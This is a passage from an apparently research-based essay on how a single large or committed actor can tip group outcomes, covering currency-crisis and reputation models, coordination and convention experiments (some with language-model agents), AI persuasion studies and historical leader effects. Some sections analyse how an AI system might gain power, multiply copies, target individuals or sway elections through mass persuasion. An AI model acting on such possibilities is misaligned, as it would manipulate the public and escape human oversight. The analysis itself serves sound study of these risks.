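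If the large trader is much better informed than the small ones, they follow him. When they see him attack, they infer that the peg can be broken, and their own estimates are too rough to change their minds. They all attack too, which breaks any peg that the traders' combined funds can break. If he stays out, so do they, and even a very weak peg survives. His share of the market doesn't affect this result. A trader with 1 per cent of the funds would have the same influence as one with 50 per cent, provided that everyone could see him and knew how good his information was.

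A badly informed leader has less influence because the others learn little about the economy from his move, though it does remove their doubt about what he will do. With $t=0.4$ and $L=0.5$, the critical state is 0.8 if he attacks and 0.3 if he doesn't, compared with 0.67 when he acts at the same time as everyone else. In this case his size does matter, and his influence falls to zero as his share falls to zero.

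Publicity can also hurt a large trader. The model leaves out price movements, which give real traders a reason to build up a position quietly. It also assumes that the large trader profits from a devaluation. Corsetti and colleagues point out that a large pension fund holding assets in the threatened currency would prefer the peg to survive, and its presence would make attacks less likely.

### What happened in real currency crises

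The evidence on actual large traders is mixed. In 1998, the International Monetary Fund concluded that hedge funds had followed other investors in Asia rather than leading them, but its study covered events only up to late 1997. A study group set up by the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, examined the turmoil of 1998 in six economies, including Hong Kong, Malaysia and Australia. It found circumstantial evidence of aggressive trading by large funds, but its members couldn't agree on whether this had destabilised the markets.

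Statistical studies are no more conclusive. As Corsetti and colleagues report, Wei and Kim found in 1997 that large participants' trading positions help to predict how much exchange rates will fluctuate, but found no consistent evidence that their trades succeed. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini confirmed this with a larger sample that included more crises. The first finding doesn't show that large traders cause the fluctuations, because well-informed traders would also take positions before trouble they had merely foreseen. Most of the crises also came when the country's economy was already worsening, and investors of every size took part.

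If the hedge funds did trade later than others in 1997, they probably weren't setting a public example for small traders to follow. They could still have made small traders bolder, since the large trader has this effect even in the model where everyone moves at once. To test for it, researchers would need to know what the small traders would have done without the large ones, which they can't observe directly in trading records.

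### When a huge crowd differs from a continuum

The currency model treats the small traders as a continuum. Pesendorfer and Levine found that this can be misleading for games played over time, even when the number of small players is huge. One of their examples is a *durable-goods monopolist*, the only seller of something that lasts, such as land or a machine.

*Bounds on the Profitability of a Durable Good Monopolist* (Berbeglia, Sloan and Vetta, 2014) gives an example with four buyers who value a product at 100, 85, 80 and 50, and the product costs nothing to make. If the seller can set only one price, the best choice is 80. Three people buy, and the profit is 240. Over a longer period, the seller could try to charge each buyer the most they would pay, starting at 100 and lowering the price step by step. That would bring in 315.

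This works if buyers can't gain by refusing. Suppose that a million people hold each of the four valuations, and that the seller keeps the price at 100 until everyone who values the good at 100 has bought it. If one of them holds out, the seller sees that one is left and doesn't lower the price. The buyer gains nothing by waiting, so she buys. Even among four million buyers, each one affects the price she will face later. Economists call the seller's strategy "Pacman", because it eats its way down the list of buyers. *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand* (Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski, 1989) showed that the standard conclusions about such sellers no longer hold when the number of buyers is finite.

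With a continuum of buyers, one refusal doesn't change total sales, so the seller can't respond to it. The price will soon drop to 85 whatever any one buyer does, so she might as well wait, and every other buyer reasons the same way. In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase conjectured that if the seller can change the price quickly enough, it will fall almost at once to the competitive level. That level is 50 here, which yields 200 for every four buyers. A seller with no rivals then competes with its own later sales, because customers know it will want to sell to those who haven't bought.

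The same seller thus gets the whole value of the product from a finite crowd but only the competitive price from a continuum. Pesendorfer and Levine show that this difference disappears if the seller observes buyers' actions with some noise, as long as the total noise doesn't shrink too fast as the crowd grows. A seller whose sales figures are off by a few hundred can't tell whether one buyer is still holding out, so it can't keep the price up until she buys. The continuum is then a good description of a large crowd.

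The contrast also depends on other details. *Coase versus Pacman* (von der Fehr and Kuhn, 1995) found that with finitely many buyers and a continuous range of prices, a patient enough seller always gets the Pacman outcome. With a continuum of buyers and a smallest unit of money, patient buyers get the Coase outcome. With finitely many buyers and prices, a wide range of outcomes is possible. Berbeglia and colleagues argue that both extreme results come from assuming that trade can go on forever. They prove that with finitely many buyers and a deadline, the seller earns between one and two times the single-price profit. In the example with four buyers and two rounds, two buy at 80 and then two buy at 50, for a profit of 260.

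A similar effect can sustain cooperation in a large population. Iijima and Oyama, in *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics*, describe a population whose members choose whether to contribute to a public good. If everyone can see exactly how many contribute, there is an equilibrium in which people contribute only as long as everybody else does. One free rider then causes later newcomers to stop contributing, however large the population, and this threat keeps everyone contributing. If people see the total only imprecisely, one person's choice has almost no effect on the others, and the threat no longer works.

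Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998), in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, found that small players become negligible as their number grows, even if the large player observes each of them separately instead of looking at a total. This result holds if the observations are noisy and the number of actions open to the large player stays bounded. The second condition matters because a player with only a few possible actions can't respond differently to each of a million people.

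In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) measure how much information a group needs to sustain cooperation. If nobody makes mistakes, a public signal that shows only whether anyone has failed to cooperate can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. But if each person has a fixed chance of slipping up, the signal stops working in a large group because someone will almost certainly slip up whatever any one person does, just as one owner's care hardly matters on an island with 1,000 fallible stretches of dyke. The amount of information needed then grows in proportion to the number of people.

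Some large organisations do gather that much information. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the federation of maple syrup producers in Quebec, which has more than 7,000 members and monitors each one's sales. It can have a rule-breaker's premises searched and the syrup impounded. Unlike a wheat buyer, a member isn't negligible, because the federation can detect what she does and respond to her alone.

### Commitment and reputation

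The durable-goods seller earns less because it can't commit to its future prices. If it could commit to charging 80 forever, buyers would have no reason to wait, and it would earn 240 for every four buyers instead of 200. A large player can sometimes get the benefits of commitment by building a reputation.

The standard example is a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, one at a time. Each competitor decides whether to enter the market. If it enters, the store either fights a price war or shares the market. Suppose the store earns 2 if the competitor stays out, 0 if it shares and −1 if it fights. A competitor gets 0 by staying out, 1 if the store shares and −1 if the store fights.

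When the last competitor enters, the store has nobody left to deter, so it shares the market. The second-last competitor can foresee this, so it knows that fighting it wouldn't deter the last one, and it enters too. By the same reasoning, all of them enter and the store never fights. The economist Reinhard Selten published this conclusion in 1978. It seems unreasonable, because if the store had already fought its first 100 competitors, the next one would surely hesitate.

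The conclusion changes if competitors think there is even a small chance, say 1 per cent, that the store is a *committed agent*, one that fights every time whatever the consequences. With these payoffs, a competitor enters only if it thinks a fight is no more than 50 per cent likely. If it enters and the store fights, competitors use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the store is committed, dividing it by the probability they had given to a fight. Because they are dividing by at most one half, the probability at least doubles with each fight, rising from 1 per cent to at least 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64 per cent. After at most six fights, nobody else enters. With 100 competitors, the store loses at most 6 and then earns 2 from each of the other 94, for a total of at least 182, compared with nothing if it had shared every time.

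Even if competitors thought at first that the chance was only one in a million, 19 fights would be enough. The store doesn't need to be committed, as long as competitors can't rule out that it is.

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a general version of this result. They consider the action to which the large player would most like to commit itself in public. If there is any positive probability that it always takes this action, then in every equilibrium its average payoff is at least close to what a real commitment would give it, provided that it is patient enough. The proof uses the same count. If $\mu$ is the initial probability of the committed type, and $q$ is how likely the action must seem before the others respond to it properly, they can fail to do so at most

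$$\frac{\log \mu}{\log q}$$

times while the large player keeps to its action. For a player who cares about thousands of future rounds, a few dozen bad ones hardly matter.

The large player has this advantage because each opponent plays only once and thinks only about the present round. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains why patient opponents are harder to influence. A patient opponent also cares about what would happen after it gives in. Even if the large player has acted the same way a thousand times while the opponent held out, it may act differently once the opponent gives in. An opponent that suspects it would then be treated worse may hold out indefinitely.

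Reputations also wear away when people observe behaviour imperfectly. If a restaurant has served good meals for years, customers will put one bad meal down to chance, so the owner can occasionally save some effort with little damage to the restaurant's reputation. These lapses add up, and customers eventually learn that the restaurant isn't committed to quality. Under fairly general conditions, the reputation disappears in the long run, although the owner may have earned a great deal from it by then. The reputation can last if customers think there is always a small chance of a new owner, or if they see only the restaurant's recent record.

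Wolitzky also discusses cases where people care about what the large player is like as well as what it does. A diner, for example, wants a cook who is both hard-working and talented. Repeating an action shows people that it will continue, but it may not convince them that the large player is the kind they want, so the guarantee does not hold in general. It does hold in the restaurant example under conditions that make consistent hard work a sign of talent too. The guarantee can also fail when two equally patient players are both trying to build reputations, even if they want the same thing. In a game where both would gain by choosing the same option, both may end up with almost nothing.

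All these results depend on the large player surviving long enough to benefit, so an actor that could lose everything in one early conflict can't rely on them. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that a successful currency attack might bring down the central bank, ending the game before the bank had established its reputation. If each of the chain store's six fights had a 30 per cent chance of bankrupting it, it would have only about a 12 per cent chance of surviving all six.

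### A crowd that follows the shocks of its largest member

In all these models, the small players need some idea of what the crowd will do. *Mean-field games* are a way of working this out for very large groups whose members keep adjusting to one another over time. Each player responds to the crowd's average behaviour instead of tracking every other player. In equilibrium, the average they expect matches the average their responses produce.

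If every player is negligible and the players' luck is independent, the luck cancels out across the crowd, so the average follows a predictable path. Iijima and Oyama prove that this is a good approximation for large finite populations when players observe the state of the crowd with noise.

In 2010 the control theorist Minyi Huang added a *major player*, whose influence on each of the others doesn't shrink as their number grows. A simplified one-step version shows what changes. Suppose that each small player's position is 0.3 times the major player's position, plus 0.4 times the crowd's average, plus an independent shock of their own. Write $X$ for the major player's position, $m$ for the crowd's average and $\bar e$ for the average of the small players' shocks. Averaging over the crowd gives

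$$m = 0.3X+0.4m+\bar e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = 0.5X+\frac{\bar e}{0.6}.$$

If every shock has a standard deviation of 1, including the one that determines $X$, the shocks to 10,000 small players move their average by only about 0.017. With a million small players, the figure is about 0.0017. The major player's shock moves the average by about 0.5 in both cases. The average stays random however large the crowd becomes, because every small player responds to that same shock.

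The major player's direct effect accounts for 0.3 of that 0.5. The other 0.2 comes from small players responding to one another, much as the small traders in the currency model become bolder partly because they expect other small traders to be bolder.

In Huang's full model, positions change over time and each player is penalized for being far from where it wants to be. A small player has to follow the major player and keep revising its forecast of the crowd's average, because it can no longer plan around one predicted path for the crowd. It can then ignore what each of the other small players does. Huang showed that these simpler strategies approach an exact equilibrium as the crowd grows. He assumed linear motion and quadratic penalties, but Nourian and Caines (2013) extended the approach to nonlinear systems and found that the major player's noise still makes the crowd's average fluctuate.

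### Assumptions that may fail for an AI system

A capable AI system could be the large player in any of these models, but some of their assumptions might not hold. In the currency model, everyone knows that the large trader profits from a devaluation. If the small traders thought he might represent a pension fund that wanted the peg to survive, they couldn't tell whether he was staying out because the economy was strong or because he had assets to protect, so they would learn less from his move. People may be similarly unsure what an AI system is trying to achieve. Reputation models allow some doubt about the large player, but they assume that the small players give some weight to the particular kind of commitment it wants to demonstrate. If the small players haven't thought of that possibility, even a long record of consistent behaviour may not convince them.

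The large trader's share is also fixed from the start and known to everyone, whereas an AI system might acquire more money or computing power during the game, or run more copies of itself. Its influence could grow very unevenly as it did so. With an attack cost of 0.4, a badly informed trader has no effect on the critical state until his share passes 0.4, and once it passes 0.5, he can settle the outcome alone in some economies. An AI system's influence while it is small could therefore be a poor guide to its influence after it grows.

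The traders in the model can only attack or stay out. Real large traders have more options, such as spreading rumours, which Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini list among the open questions. An AI system might find moves nobody else had considered, in which case the small players couldn't work out their best response in advance.

The number of actions available to the large player also matters, because the 1998 result of Fudenberg and colleagues on when small players are negligible holds only if that number stays bounded as the number of small players grows. An AI system that could treat each of a million people differently, in separate conversations, wouldn't meet this condition. It might then be able to reward or punish people individually, as the syrup federation does, if it had accurate enough information about each of them.

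## Experiments with one or a few committed agents in a group

Every trader in the currency model can work out how the others will respond to the large trader, whereas real people have to guess and learn from what happened last time. Several research teams have placed one or a few agents in a group of people or language models and measured how far the rest followed.

### One low choice in a group of fifteen

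The economists van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule in the laboratory. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the details. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. A player's payoff for the round, in US cents, was

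$$60 + 20 \times (\text{lowest effort in the group}) - 10 \times (\text{own effort}).$$

Each player earned 130 cents if everybody chose 7 and 70 cents if everybody chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. After each round, the experimenters announced the lowest choice, and the same group played again.

First choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 per cent of players had dropped to an effort of 1. Some groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing, and 84 per cent of players chose 7 straight away, rising to 96 per cent by the fifth round. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84 per cent were at 1 within five rounds, even though they had just seen nearly everyone choose 7.

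How sure each player must be of the others explains much of this. Suppose a player is choosing between 7 and 1. Choosing 1 earns 70 cents for certain. Choosing 7 earns 130 if all the others choose 7 and 10 if any of them chooses 1, so it is worth choosing only if there is at least a 50 per cent chance that they all choose 7. She therefore needs to be 50 per cent sure of a single partner, but about 95 per cent sure of each of 14 others who decide independently. Crawford observes that most people seem to consider the highest effort a good bet in small groups but not in large ones.

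As on Hirshleifer's island, a committed agent that always chooses 1 keeps the group's minimum at 1, while one that always chooses 7 can raise the minimum only by encouraging the others to choose higher numbers. In *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013) tested this with groups of four in which one player chose publicly before the other three. They found that a leader could help a group do better but was far from guaranteeing success. An earlier version of the work, *Leadership in a Weak-Link Game* (Gillet, Cartwright and Van Vugt, 2009), reported that leaders did not change how people first played and that any gains came over time. Volunteers and randomly appointed leaders did about equally well.

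A leader's example removes less doubt in groups larger than four. With the payoffs above, a follower in a group of four who sees the leader choose 7 has two other people to worry about instead of three, so the confidence she needs in each of them falls from 79 to 71 per cent. In a group of 15, it falls only from 95.2 to 94.8 per cent. To raise the choices of a large group, a leader would have to make the followers more confident in one another, as the large trader does in the currency model.

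### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

A convention such as a shared name for something works differently, because one dissenter can't spoil it for everyone. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Partners earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. They saw only each other's choices and didn't know the group's size. Every group soon settled on one name.

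The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name. In each of five trials, they compared a group in which these committed agents made up less than 25 per cent with one in which they made up 25 per cent or more. All five smaller minorities failed, including the largest, which made up 21 per cent of its group. In those groups, an average of 6 per cent of the ordinary members were using the new name by the final round. All five larger minorities won over most of the group. Minorities of 25 to 27 per cent converted 72 to 100 per cent of the ordinary members.

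A minority can win because people rely on a limited number of recent encounters. Suppose that everyone remembers their last 12 partners and uses whichever name most of them used, tossing a coin to break a tie. If 20 per cent of the group is committed to the new name and everyone else uses the old one, an ordinary member has about a 1.2 per cent chance of having met enough of the minority to switch. Those who switch make it slightly more likely that others will, but the process stalls with fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary members using the new name at any one time. If 25 per cent of the group is committed, the initial chance is 3.4 per cent. Each wave of switching is then large enough to cause a larger one, until almost everyone has changed. In this calculation the tipping point lies between 24 and 25 per cent. Centola and colleagues report 24.3 per cent for large populations in their simulations,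 which used a memory of 12 encounters because that fitted their participants' behaviour.

In one trial, the successful minority had only one more member than the unsuccessful one. That extra person may have been pivotal, like the rioter with a threshold of 1 in Granovetter's crowd, but only because several others were already trying to bring about the same change. The two groups also had different members, so chance may have affected the result.

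Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent isn't a universal figure. People with longer memories are harder to move to a new convention, and the participants had no attachment to the old name beyond the money. Giving simulated people a built-in preference for the old convention raised the necessary share only slightly, but the experiment didn't test this with real people.

The outcome in the model depends on the minority's share of encounters, so one actor with many accounts could in principle supply the whole minority. The researchers suggest extending the work to social media and cite research on the "50 Cent Party", groups that the Chinese government reportedly gives incentives to steer online discussion.

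### The same test on language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models in place of people. Each agent saw its last few rounds and its score, then chose between the letters Q and M. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Their instructions didn't mention that they belonged to a larger group. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, so they had the same leanings.

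When a group started with no history, it usually settled on M. The researchers call M the strong convention and Q the weak one. They then started groups in which everyone already agreed on one letter and added agents committed to the other. The table gives the number of committed agents needed to overturn the agreement.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M (strong) | To overturn Q (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
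| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The share of committed agents needed to change a group's choice ranges from zero to two thirds. In the first row, one agent in 48 switched all the others from Q to M. It was pushing the group towards a letter the group would have picked anyway, since Llama-3-70B groups chose M in all 40 runs that started from scratch. The result is therefore not a clear case of a decisive actor. Moving a Llama-3-70B group from M to Q took six committed agents. Groups of Llama-3.1-70B abandoned Q without any committed agent.

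Tests of single agents didn't reveal this leaning. On its first choice, a Llama-3.1-70B agent picked Q and M about equally often. A preference appeared once it had a history of play. After playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, it chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small asymmetries like this built up over repeated encounters until the whole group shared the preference. Measuring how easily a population of AI agents could be tipped therefore requires testing the agents as a group.

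The percentages are rough because Ashery and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, and only three times for Llama-3-70B, whose agents also had a shorter memory and a larger group. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have different biases. The committed agents had no special ability and only repeated one letter. The researchers leave mixed-model groups to future work, so their results don't show what a more capable model could do among weaker ones.

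### Three simple bots in a network of twenty

In the convention experiments, the committed agents worked against what the group had settled on. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, studied agents that shared the group's goal. They recruited 4,000 people for 230 sessions, each with a network of 20 positions. Everyone had to choose green, orange or purple so that no two neighbours had the same colour. Players had five minutes and could see only their neighbours' colours. A faster solution earned the whole group more money.

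Groups of people alone solved 20 of 30 networks, with a median time of 232 seconds. They often got stuck. For example, two neighbours might both be green, while each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one. If either changes colour, they will clash with someone else, so neither does. The group can then solve the network only if someone makes a move that looks wrong locally but lets the others rearrange their colours.

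In most of the other sessions, three bots replaced three people. A bot chose whichever colour reduced its own conflicts, but some bots picked a colour at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The researchers tried each type of bot in the best-connected, least-connected and randomly chosen positions.

Only one of the nine combinations, bots with 10 per cent randomness in central positions, differed significantly from people playing alone. Those groups solved 17 of 20 networks, and the median time fell to 103 seconds. Bots with no randomness made the people around them more rigid, so deadlocks lasted longer. Bots with 30 per cent randomness broke deadlocks but created too many new conflicts. Bots in outlying positions had few neighbours to influence. The central bots with 10 per cent randomness also changed how people played with one another, which cleared conflicts between players with no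 direct link to a bot.

The researchers also tested committed agents in the strict sense. They calculated a complete solution in advance, which no player had, and fixed the three central positions at the right colours for the whole game. As far as 20 sessions could show, these groups did no better than groups with slightly random bots in the central positions, which had no information beyond their neighbours' colours.

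Only one of the nine comparisons was significant, so the result should be treated with some caution. If the bots had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would look this strong about 13 per cent of the time. However, a joint test of all the conditions also found a difference. In a further experiment with 340 people, groups that knew about the bots solved the task about as quickly as those that didn't. The bots helped most when the network had few possible solutions. They were also helping people do what they were already being paid to do, which is much easier than imposing an outcome people don't want.

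A bot can also influence a group by changing the links between its other members. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, report that even a single simple bot could promote cooperation this way.

### AI against expert persuaders

None of these agents argued for anything, but current language models can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the change with that in a control group who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated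 to politics.

Ordinary people working as persuaders shifted opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they shifted opinion by 9.7 points. No person's estimated effect was as high as the AI average.

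The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the advantage. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, so they offered little resistance to a persuader that made them up.

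In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. The donations were real, but the stakes were very low.

### From changing minds to settling outcomes

These effects on individuals are large. Whether they could decide an election or a policy depends on how many people the system reaches, how long the effects last and what the other side does.

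In the earlier example of an electorate of a million that leans 51 to 49, the majority leads by 20,000 votes. If an AI system talks to 100,000 of the majority's supporters and converts one in ten, 10,000 votes move to the other side and the lead disappears. At 14 minutes each, the median length in the opinion experiments, the conversations would take about 23,000 hours. That is about a year's full-time work for 13 people, which a well-funded human campaign could afford. Getting 100,000 voters to spend a quarter of an hour in conversation would be harder. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they note that differences in exposure usually matter more in mass persuasion than differences in how convincing each message is.

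The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, 2,782 of those in the opinion experiments replied. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. If conversions faded at the same rate as the AI's effect on opinions, and the election came ten months after the conversations, the system would need about 680,000 conversations to close the same gap, but the majority has only 510,000 supporters.

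A system that spoke to people just before a vote would avoid much of this problem, because an election result stands for years even if the converts drift back within weeks. It might also talk to the same people many times, but these experiments don't yet show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or weaken.

A rival could cancel the gain entirely. Each participant in a conversation heard one persuader argue one side, but voters hear from both sides. If both parties use equally good systems and reach equally many people, their efforts should roughly offset each other. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power might then pass to the companies that supply the systems, which could decide what positions their models will argue for. A company that supplied both parties could shift the outcome toward one of them even if both had equal access. Such a company would be closer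 to a decisive actor than the best of many competing persuaders.

### What a closed group leaves out

Experimenters can vary one factor and assign people to groups at random, so they can separate a committed agent's effect from the conditions that made the group ready to change. This is rarely possible with historical records. The convention experiments show that, at least under some conditions, a minority with no authority, money or arguments can overturn an established practice.

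Changing a whole society is much harder for a committed minority than changing a group of 24. In the simulations by Centola and colleagues, the necessary share hardly changed as the population grew from 20 to 100,000 people. But a minority that needs a quarter of the population needs six people in a group of 24 and 15 million in a country of 60 million. The simulations also let anyone meet anyone else, whereas most people mainly deal with a few dozen others who know one another. A minority might therefore win over some neighbourhoods but spread no further, or it might need far fewer people to win over one tightly knit group.

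Laboratory participants also had very few ways to respond. Those in the convention games couldn't see that a minority was working together, warn one another, expel anyone or change the payments. They could only pick a name for the next round. A society has courts, journalists and rival organisations, and it may have months to use them.

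## Evidence from history on leaders, conquerors and large firms

Nobody assigns leaders to countries at random, so it is hard to tell whether a leader changed events or was just in office when they changed. A few researchers have found cases in which chance determined who led a country.

### The great-man dispute

In 1841 the historian Thomas Carlyle wrote that "the history of the world is but the biography of great men". The philosopher Herbert Spencer answered in the 1870s that a society has to produce its great men before they can change it. The psychologist William James replied to Spencer in 1880 that exceptional people, like Darwin's variations in animals, appear for reasons that have little to do with politics, and society then either takes them up or ignores them. In *The Hero in History* (1943), the philosopher Sidney Hook distinguished "eventful" people from "event-making" ones.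 An eventful person happens to stand at a turning point and does what almost anyone could have done, like the Dutch boy who put his finger in the dyke, or Granovetter's rioter who joins once one other person has. An event-making person helps to create the turning point through unusual ability or will, and Hook's main example was Lenin.

Friedrich Engels thought that if Napoleon had never lived, someone else would have taken his place. This view can be tested, because if leaders are replaceable, swapping one for another shouldn't change much.

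### When a leader dies by chance

Ordinary changes of leader are a poor test of how leaders affect the economy, because voters tend to remove governments after recessions and coups are more common in bad times. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore looked only at national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Across 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 77 such deaths, 57 of which had usable growth data for the years before and after. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

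On average, growth neither rose nor fell after the deaths, as one would expect if successors are as likely to be better as worse. But the changes in both directions were unusually large. In these countries, annual growth has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, or a variance of 36. A five-year average then has a variance of 36/5, or 7.2, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 14.4 even if leaders make no difference. Around the 57 deaths, the variance was 31 per cent higher, an excess of about 4.5. If the old and new leaders contribute equally and independently to that excess, each accounts for about 2.25, which is a standard deviation of 1.5. So a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, which would make a country about 16 per cent richer over ten years.

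If leaders didn't matter, one version of the test would still give a result this strong about 6 per cent of the time, and the other about 2 per cent. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence. Jones and Olken also ran the test on false dates five or six years before each death and found nothing unusual. They also found that growth beforehand didn't predict when leaders would die.

Across the 29 deaths of autocrats, the estimate rose to 2.1 points a year, while the 22 deaths in democracies produced no detectable change. Among the autocrats, the effect was strong in countries without political parties and undetectable in countries with them, although the group without parties contains only nine deaths.

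A sudden death might also disrupt a government for a while, whoever takes over. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, avoided this problem with a method that doesn't rely on deaths. They measured how closely changes in growth from 1876 to 2010 matched changes of leader. Then they shuffled the order of each country's leaders 1,000 times, keeping the length of each term, and measured the fit each time. A long boom would improve the fit of the shuffled orders as much as that of the real one. The real order fitted better than all but 3 of the shuffles, and the implied effect was again about 1.5 points. They found the effect in countries that had switched between autocracy and democracy and, less certainly, in permanent autocracies, but found little sign of it in permanent democracies.

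Identifying which leaders mattered is much harder. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of individual leaders since 1950 and could distinguish them from zero for only about 45 out of 650 leaders. Growth during a leader's time in office was a worse guide to the leader's contribution than assuming that every leader contributes nothing, because luck and lasting features of the country affect growth far more than the leader does. Their best method shrinks a leader's apparent contribution by a factor of about six.

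Mozambique shows why this caution is needed. Under Samora Machel, its economy shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year for 11 years. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, it grew by 2.4 per cent a year. His successor did move towards free markets and peace with the insurgents. But Machel's years also included a guerrilla war and the flight of most Portuguese settlers, and it isn't obvious how much of either to blame on him.

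### Assassins who hit and assassins who miss

In 1939 bad weather stopped Hitler from flying back to Berlin, so he left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train. If he had stayed another 13 minutes, a bomb would probably have killed him. Jones and Olken used this kind of luck systematically in *Hit or Miss?* (2007, final version 2009). Countries where somebody tries to shoot the leader are unusual, so comparing them with peaceful countries would be misleading. But once the assassin has fired, whether the bullet hits is largely a matter of chance.

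Jones and Olken searched newspaper archives back to 1875 and found 298 attempts on national leaders, 59 of which succeeded. Their main comparison uses the 251 attempts in which the assassin fired a gun or set off a bomb. Before the attack, the countries where the leader died looked much like those where the leader survived. Of the eight characteristics they compared, including war, democracy and the leader's time in office, only population differed clearly.

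Assassinating an autocrat made a move to democracy by the following year 13 percentage points more likely than a failed attempt did. Over the next 20 years, the share of later leaders who took office lawfully was also 19 points higher after a successful attempt. Killing a democratic leader changed neither outcome. Killing a leader did not make new wars more or less likely. There was weaker evidence that it intensified small conflicts already under way and helped to end large ones.

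These figures compare successful attempts with failed ones, so part of the difference could come from autocrats who survive and then crack down. Jones and Olken used less secure assumptions to separate the effect of a leader's death from that of a failed attempt, and most of the difference seemed to come from the deaths. Failed attempts appeared to make democracy slightly less likely. Because about three quarters of attempts fail, their combined effect roughly offsets that of the successful ones. Assassination attempts therefore make a country's future less predictable but, on average, do little to move it towards democracy.

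An autocrat's survival clearly matters, but a 13-point difference is far from decisive, since in most cases the system of government stayed the same whether or not the leader lived.

### How institutions limit one person

Hereditary monarchies provide a much longer record, because birth decided who would rule. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studied 339 European monarchs in 13 states between about 1000 and 1800, using inbreeding as a source of chance differences in their ability. Royal families married relatives for centuries without knowing the harm it did, and the more inbred monarchs tended to be less able. Carlos II of Spain was the son of an uncle and niece, but he was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. About half of his inbreeding came from marriages further back in the family tree, and nobody at the time could have worked out how much they added.

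Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that a monarch one standard deviation more able than average expanded the state's territory by about 16 per cent and its urban population by about 14 per cent. Ability made almost no difference where a parliament or similar body substantially limited the monarch's power. The ability ratings build on the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an early twentieth-century historian who may have rated kings more highly if their reigns went well. Using inbreeding to predict ability reduces this problem, because a monarch's ancestry was fixed before the reign began.

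A constitution is partly a rule for combining individual choices into a collective decision. An autocrat with no party or legislature to constrain him is like a committee member who has five votes when everyone else has one. A prime minister who needs the agreement of a cabinet, a parliament and the courts has more influence than anyone else but can still lose. The same person could therefore be close to decisive in one country and have only ordinary influence in another.

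A leader's effect also depends on the outcome. Berry and Fowler found that American state governors affected tax revenue and property crime, but found no clear effect on income or employment. They found no sign that mayors affected any outcome they studied, and little evidence that chief executives changed their firms' performance. Sports coaches had clear effects on their teams' results.

A null result for democracies could also mean that elections keep choosing people of similar quality, a possibility that Berry and Fowler raise. All these methods detect differences between leaders, so they would find no effect if leaders were similar, even if the office were very powerful. A null result therefore doesn't show that a democracy could safely give the office to someone chosen at random, let alone to something unlike any previous candidate.

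### How one firm can move a whole economy

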